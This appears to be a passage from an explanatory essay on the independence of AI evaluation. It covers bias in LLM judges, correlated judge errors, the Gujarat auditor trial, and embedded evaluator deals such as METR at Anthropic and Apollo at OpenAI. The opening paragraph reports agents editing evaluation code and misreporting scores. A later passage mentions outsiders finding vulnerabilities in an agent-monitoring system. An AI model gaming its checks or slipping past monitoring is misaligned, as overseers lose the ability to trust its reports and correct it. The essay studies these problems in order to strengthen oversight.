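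The figure of one half combines two agent designs, so one design may have usually altered the evaluation while the other rarely did. It also counts any edit to the evaluation code, whatever the reason. Both language models were small and are now old. The results for the defences depend less on the model, because an agent can't change a score that the harness calculates elsewhere from a clean copy of the code, though it can still write a different number in its report.

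### Whether the judge's maker matters

Locking the evaluation code does not make the judge it uses impartial. This might matter in *Into the Unknown*, where the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, and two of the nine agents it graded come from OpenAI. Those two agents had by far the fewest failures.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked this result by having a model from another vendor regrade 30 of the papers with the same prompt and criteria. The official judge had passed six of the 30, and the second judge passed 12. It passed seven that the official judge had failed and failed one that the official judge had passed. Neither judge was erratic, since each gave nearly the same verdicts when it graded a paper again. The table shows the share of integrity criteria that the papers failed:

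| Agents from | Official judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, so OpenAI's agents lead even without an OpenAI judge. The second judge reduced the failure rate most for Anthropic's agents when measured in percentage points, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues consider consistent with a judge favouring its own vendor. But in proportional terms it reduced the rate most for OpenAI's agents, by 63% compared with 51% for Anthropic's. The differences between the groups could also be due to chance. The two judges ran in different software and had different access to the files, so even a clear difference would not show that the vendor was the cause.

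CrossAudit, the system that Dong studied, won't run an audit if the auditor and the model that wrote the work have the same declared vendor. To test the premise of this rule, Dong left the writer's vendor undeclared and compared two auditors on short programs by Claude Haiku 4.5. Of these programs, 110 had passed the tests that Haiku could see but failed hidden ones, and 150 had passed both. The auditors were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Haiku. Each auditor read every program eight times, and Dong counted a program as flagged if the auditor found a fault serious enough to block it in any reading.

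| What counts as a flag | Auditor | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious faults only | Other vendor (Terra) | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Serious faults only | Same vendor (Sonnet) | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any fault | Other vendor (Terra) | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Any fault | Same vendor (Sonnet) | 59.1% | 34.0% |

The case for the vendor rule depends on which findings count. It looks strong when only serious faults count, because Terra flagged 26.4 percentage points more of the faulty programs than Sonnet did. When every finding counted, Sonnet led by 24.6 points, evidently because it found plenty to criticise but rarely called it serious. Sonnet also flagged more correct programs when every finding counted. Both auditors then flagged faulty programs at about 1.7 or 1.8 times the rate for correct ones, so neither was clearly better at telling them apart.

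Repeated readings also favoured Terra. CrossAudit runs the Claude models at a temperature of 0, which makes their answers nearly the same every time. It doesn't set a temperature for Terra, whose answers vary, and eight varied readings find more faulty programs than eight nearly identical ones. After one reading, Terra had flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs and Sonnet 0.6%, a gap of 10.1 points. The other seven readings added 19.3 points for Terra and 3.0 for Sonnet.

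Sonnet and Terra differ in much more than their maker, so the remaining gap might reflect how readily each model rates a fault as serious. To isolate the effect of the vendor, each auditor would have to assess work from both vendors, with the same settings and similar false-alarm rates. The vendor would be a plausible cause if Sonnet were lenient only towards Claude's programs, but not if it were equally lenient towards all programs.

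Dong's study was partly independent. Hidden tests decided which of the programs were faulty, so no model's opinion affected that part. But Claude designed the studies, analysed the results and wrote the paper under Dong's direction. GPT-6 Astra then reviewed every report, although it was one of the auditors in the study. The paper discloses all of this.

### Judges that prefer their own kind of answer

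Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used a design in which every judge graded every competitor. They took four families of openly available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and had each family's judge compare pairs of answers. No judge graded an answer that it had written itself. The scores below run from 0, if an answer from that family loses every comparison, to 1, if it wins them all:

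| Family | Score from its own judge | Its judge's average score for the other families | Its average score from the other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

Comparing the first and last columns of scores shows how much a judge favours its own family, because the answers stay the same and only the judge changes. By this measure, Qwen's and Yi's judges both favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points, and the preference across all four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing the first two columns is misleading because the quality of the answers also differs. It makes Qwen's judge seem to favour its own family by 16 points and Yi's judge seem fair, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst, so a fair judge should have preferred Qwen's and marked down Yi's.

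Part of the preference may come from familiarity. Text from the judges' own model family was easier for them to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. The order of the answers was another source of error. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge picked a different winner when the two answers were swapped.

Those models are from 2024, but newer ones show a similar bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. For each answer, the researchers calculated

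bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author.

If the other judges rank an answer 4.5 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 1.5 positions. The bias averaged 1.22 positions across all the answers, and all eight models favoured their own work. In simulated conversations with patients, the average was about half as large. The formula measures disagreement between judges, so it can't show which judge was right about a given answer.

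*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so no set was in any model's own words. The judges showed no preference for their own choices when they didn't know who had made them. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

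The two studies are compatible if judges respond to familiar wording or reasoning when no label is present. Their results on labels agree less well. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. The labels were model names, and a model may not recognize a name such as "claude-opus-5" as its own. Removing labels is easy and worthwhile, but it will not remove the bias if the text is in a style familiar to the judge.

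### Mistakes that judges share

A judge can also pass a wrong answer, without favouring any system, because it would have given the same answer itself. If neither the shop's assistant nor the judge treats delivery dates as private, the assistant will tell a husband when his wife's order will arrive, and the judge will find nothing wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models grade other models without an answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers it could not recognise.

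Using judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each judge agreed with the dataset's label 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

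If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, a standard approximation for the number of independent judges they are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

These three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3/(1 + 2 × 0.56)). A panel of ten judges built from smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5. Choosing the most capable models from different companies made little difference. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google.

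Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. If one label in 20 were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on 3% of the pairs, each judge would appear about 92% accurate when measured against the labels, and the correlation between their errors would be about 0.59. Both figures are close to the study's. However, the same three judges' errors had a correlation of 0.60 on a second dataset, where their accuracy was only 71%. Labeling mistakes could explain that only if about a quarter of the labels were wrong, or at least open to dispute.

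*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges from different vendors made similar mistakes, even when some were specialised grading models. The paper offers possible explanations, including similar training, overly literal reading of the criteria and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't distinguish between them.

Choosing judges only for their independence can also produce a less accurate panel. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones, its effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok together. *Correlated Errors* recommends calibrating judges on examples with trusted answers, as do Hossain and colleagues. For the shop, the manager could label 50 transcripts herself, including some awkward cases such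 as the delivery date. If all the judges miss the same cases, adding another similar model will not help.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Somebody also has to choose the judge and the people who run it. The best evidence on how that choice affects a report comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator there required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

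Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories. About half kept the existing arrangement. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
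- In the second year, they paid auditors partly according to their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

The trial is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted the reports, but it doesn't show which of the four changes improved them. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the client, while repeat measurements made it risky to report false readings. The repeat measurements worked only because there was a correct reading that a second engineer could obtain. A report on whether an AI system is safe usually involves more judgement, so an auditor could slant the conclusion without recording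 anything false.

AI companies still choose their own outside evaluators, as experts quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* point out. Payment arrangements vary. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded" evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company, and will fund Accenture's work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

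METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but METR accepts access to models and free use of them. A developer that dislikes METR's findings could decline to renew that access. In Gujarat, by contrast, a factory in the new system had no say over whether its auditor came back.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

METR's access has grown quickly. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit carried out its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

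In September, Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The two companies have since published rather different terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and NDTV describe Anthropic's agreement with METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) describe one of OpenAI's agreements:

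| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for security, commercial or technical reasons |
| Publication | No prior approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

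METR can publicly dispute a redaction, but it can't reveal what Anthropic removed. Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. The limit on supporting evidence may also leave readers without the artifacts they need to check an independent conclusion.

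These are each company's best-known arrangements, and others are narrower. Anthropic plans three levels of access, according to NDTV. At the lowest level, evaluators examine a limited question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic report on those terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also publish findings.

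In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's two further planned assessments at the company would be "less expansive" in scope than METR had proposed. Mother Jones argues that an investigation isn't independent if its subject has the final say over so much of it. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a disinterested critic, but readers can compare its objection with the published terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

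Negotiations over such terms can be difficult because the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. One useful compromise is to state how the redactions affect the conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they no longer have to guess whether the missing information matters.

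All these arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI links its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the leading developers agreed to independent checks of their safety controls. Trump and six technology companies signed the accord in September 2026, but it has no legal force.

### Whether insiders are better placed

One argument against independence is that it makes reports worse, because outsiders know too little about the system. A company's own staff know which log is incomplete, which setting somebody changed last month and which result looks odd. An outsider may spend most of a short visit learning things that any employee could explain in an hour.

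The three people who carried out METR's August investigation had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than a human researcher's, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A report by outside investigators can therefore have the same faults as any other automated report, particularly if they have little time to check it.

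Outsiders also make mistakes of their own. An outside partner supplied the exercises in which Claude unexpectedly had internet access.

But people with inside knowledge can still look in the wrong place, as Anthropic's incomplete July search for such incidents showed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents after testing it for three weeks. OpenAI's engineers knew the system better, but they had not been trying to defeat it in the same way.

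An outsider sometimes needs little technical knowledge of the system to see a problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the use of an internal survey, citing the sample size, the framing and the granularity of the questions. An employee could have raised the same objections, but might have found it harder to publish them. The review is also some evidence that an evaluator can publicly criticise a developer it depends on for access.

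Developers can close part of the knowledge gap by sharing much of what their staff know. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. But all three sources come from the developer, so a reviewer who relies on them can find weak reasoning more easily than omitted facts. Direct access to logs and models makes it harder to leave facts out, if the reviewer has enough time to use it.

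The case for using insiders is strongest for jobs that require detailed knowledge of the system, such as building the harness and diagnosing a failed run. It is much weaker for choosing the pass criterion, selecting which runs to show or deciding whether to publish, because knowing the system better also makes it easier to make choices that favour it. The shop could let the developer's engineers run the harness and explain failures such as an expired password, while the testing firm writes the customer messages on the day of the test and receives every transcript directly.
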